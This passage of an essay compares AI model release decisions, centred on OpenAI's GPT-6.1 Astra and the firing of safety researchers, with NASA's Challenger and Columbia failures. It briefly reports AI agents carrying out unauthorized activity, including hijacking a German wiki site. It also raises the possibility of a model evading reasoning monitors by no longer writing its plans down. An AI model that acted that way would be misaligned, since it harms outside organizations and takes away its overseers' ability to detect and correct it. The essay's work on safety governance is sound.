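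OpenAI also received specific objections. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher, wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He posted a link to an outside researcher's proposal in an internal channel that included Pachocki. In August he and some colleagues wrote their own version. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Unlike Thiokol's engineers in 1986, he apparently reached the company's leaders with his argument in his own words.

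Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The three denied leaking anything. Korbak said managers told him, with nothing in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which he said was his job. Balesni said managers told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. Wang said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's e-mail, using access she had asked the company to remove. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had written to its safety leadership.

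The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI was legitimately investigating a leak about Astra's design, and its investigators found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with the outsider the investigators suspected. But OpenAI has not published the specific violations. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would also deny it, so remaining employees can learn little from its denial. The researchers' denials are limited in the same way, since someone who had leaked would probably deny it too.

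Whistleblowers have limited legal protection. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, who said California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or somebody inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He knew of no law that would protect disclosures to an outside safety organization, and thought there probably should not be one. So an employee who gives METR information without permission may lose their job, even if METR is the outsider best able to understand it.

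The firings may discourage others from speaking up, whatever the reason for them. In a letter quoted in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the researchers claim that former colleagues are now "afraid to speak". This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company, but it is plausible. Thiokol's transfers of Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald also looked like punishment, whatever the company intended. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. Similar rules could have helped Columbia's engineers when managers asked them for a "mandatory need".

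### Where the comparison breaks down

A shuttle crew could not turn back while the boosters were burning, but a company can release a model in stages and withdraw it. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. A staged release is more like Columbia's 16 days in orbit than Challenger's launch, because there is time to look for damage and respond. The exception is an open-weights release, in which the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run a copy and the developer cannot recall it. Withdrawing a model also does not undo harm already done. By early October, OpenAI had warned more than 100 outside organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

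AI models also differ from the shuttle in how often they are used. A shuttle flew a few times a year, while a popular model may do millions of tasks a day. If, hypothetically, a model did something seriously harmful once in a million tasks, that would happen about five times a day at five million tasks a day. But a company can also learn much faster than NASA could. About three million tasks without such an event would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one in a million, a far tighter limit than 24 shuttle flights could give. This estimate holds only if monitors catch the failures and the new tasks resemble the old ones. Past tasks are a weaker guide to a more capable model, or one with new tools, just as past flights were a weaker guide to a launch in colder weather than ever before.

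AI companies also have no limit like Thiokol's 53°F. The engineers could propose one because temperature was easy to measure and they knew the coldest flight so far. Every new model is outside past experience in some way, so a rule against untried conditions would block all of them. OpenAI has a written threshold for dangerous ability, but it depends on imprecise terms such as "many" systems. Safeguards lack even a threshold like that, and *Path to Astra* does not give a refusal rate that would have been too low to release the model.

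Competition makes it harder to judge whether an AI company should wait. NASA had no rival ready to fly the same mission if it delayed. If one AI company waits and another releases a similar model, the first loses customers and the public may be no safer. But a pause can make it easier for others to wait. After OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi argued that Anthropic could now more easily delay its own next models.

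Outsiders know much less about these decisions than about NASA's. The Rogers Commission questioned the managers under oath and obtained their charts and certificates. METR and Redwood had six days for their first investigation at OpenAI, and METR said the company redacted some findings from the later review. Most of what the public knows comes from the companies' statements or from employees in dispute with them. More may come out, because California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

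### Questions for a release decision

The findings about NASA suggest questions an AI company could ask before releasing a model, using it internally or continuing to train it, although NASA's procedures would not fit such a company.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove a danger before managers would look for one. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers what to do when the evidence about an alert is inconclusive. Developers also need a rule for inconclusive evidence about a release, written down before the test results arrive, including what evidence would end the wait.

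Whoever decides whether to release a model should first read the strongest objection in its author's own words. Arnold Aldrich never heard Thiokol's case, and Linda Ham heard a summary that left out most of the engineers' doubts. Whoever decides should also ask for objections before giving an opinion, which George Hardy did not do.

Before releasing a model, an AI company could ask how many exceptions it has already made and who sees the total. At NASA, neither Jesse Moore nor Aldrich knew about Lawrence Mulloy's six waivers. An AI company's exceptions would include releasing a model that failed a test, moving a deadline for a safeguard, lowering a threshold, or leaving an incident unreported. According to Nolan, OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed it only after independent researchers did.

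Each time a damaged O-ring held, NASA's reviewers widened what they considered normal. A company could make a similar mistake if it only checks that each AI model is no worse than the last one. It can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed safety standard.

Before the Challenger launch, Marshall's managers assumed that the secondary O-ring would work in conditions that made the primary one fail. AI companies should test their backup safeguards for the same weakness. If a company relies on reading a model's reasoning, it should test whether its monitors still catch a model that has stopped writing its plans down.

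One question for an AI release is who can stop it and whom they work for. The Columbia board objected to the shuttle program paying the safety staff who checked it. In its November account, OpenAI says that its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal safety group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board, which leaves open when a review is compulsory. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the leaders of that work all reported to its head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). TNW also lists three other safety teams that OpenAI lost between May 2024 and February 2026. A clear rule would name the people who must agree to a release, include at least one whose job and budget do not depend on it, and set out what happens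 if that person refuses.
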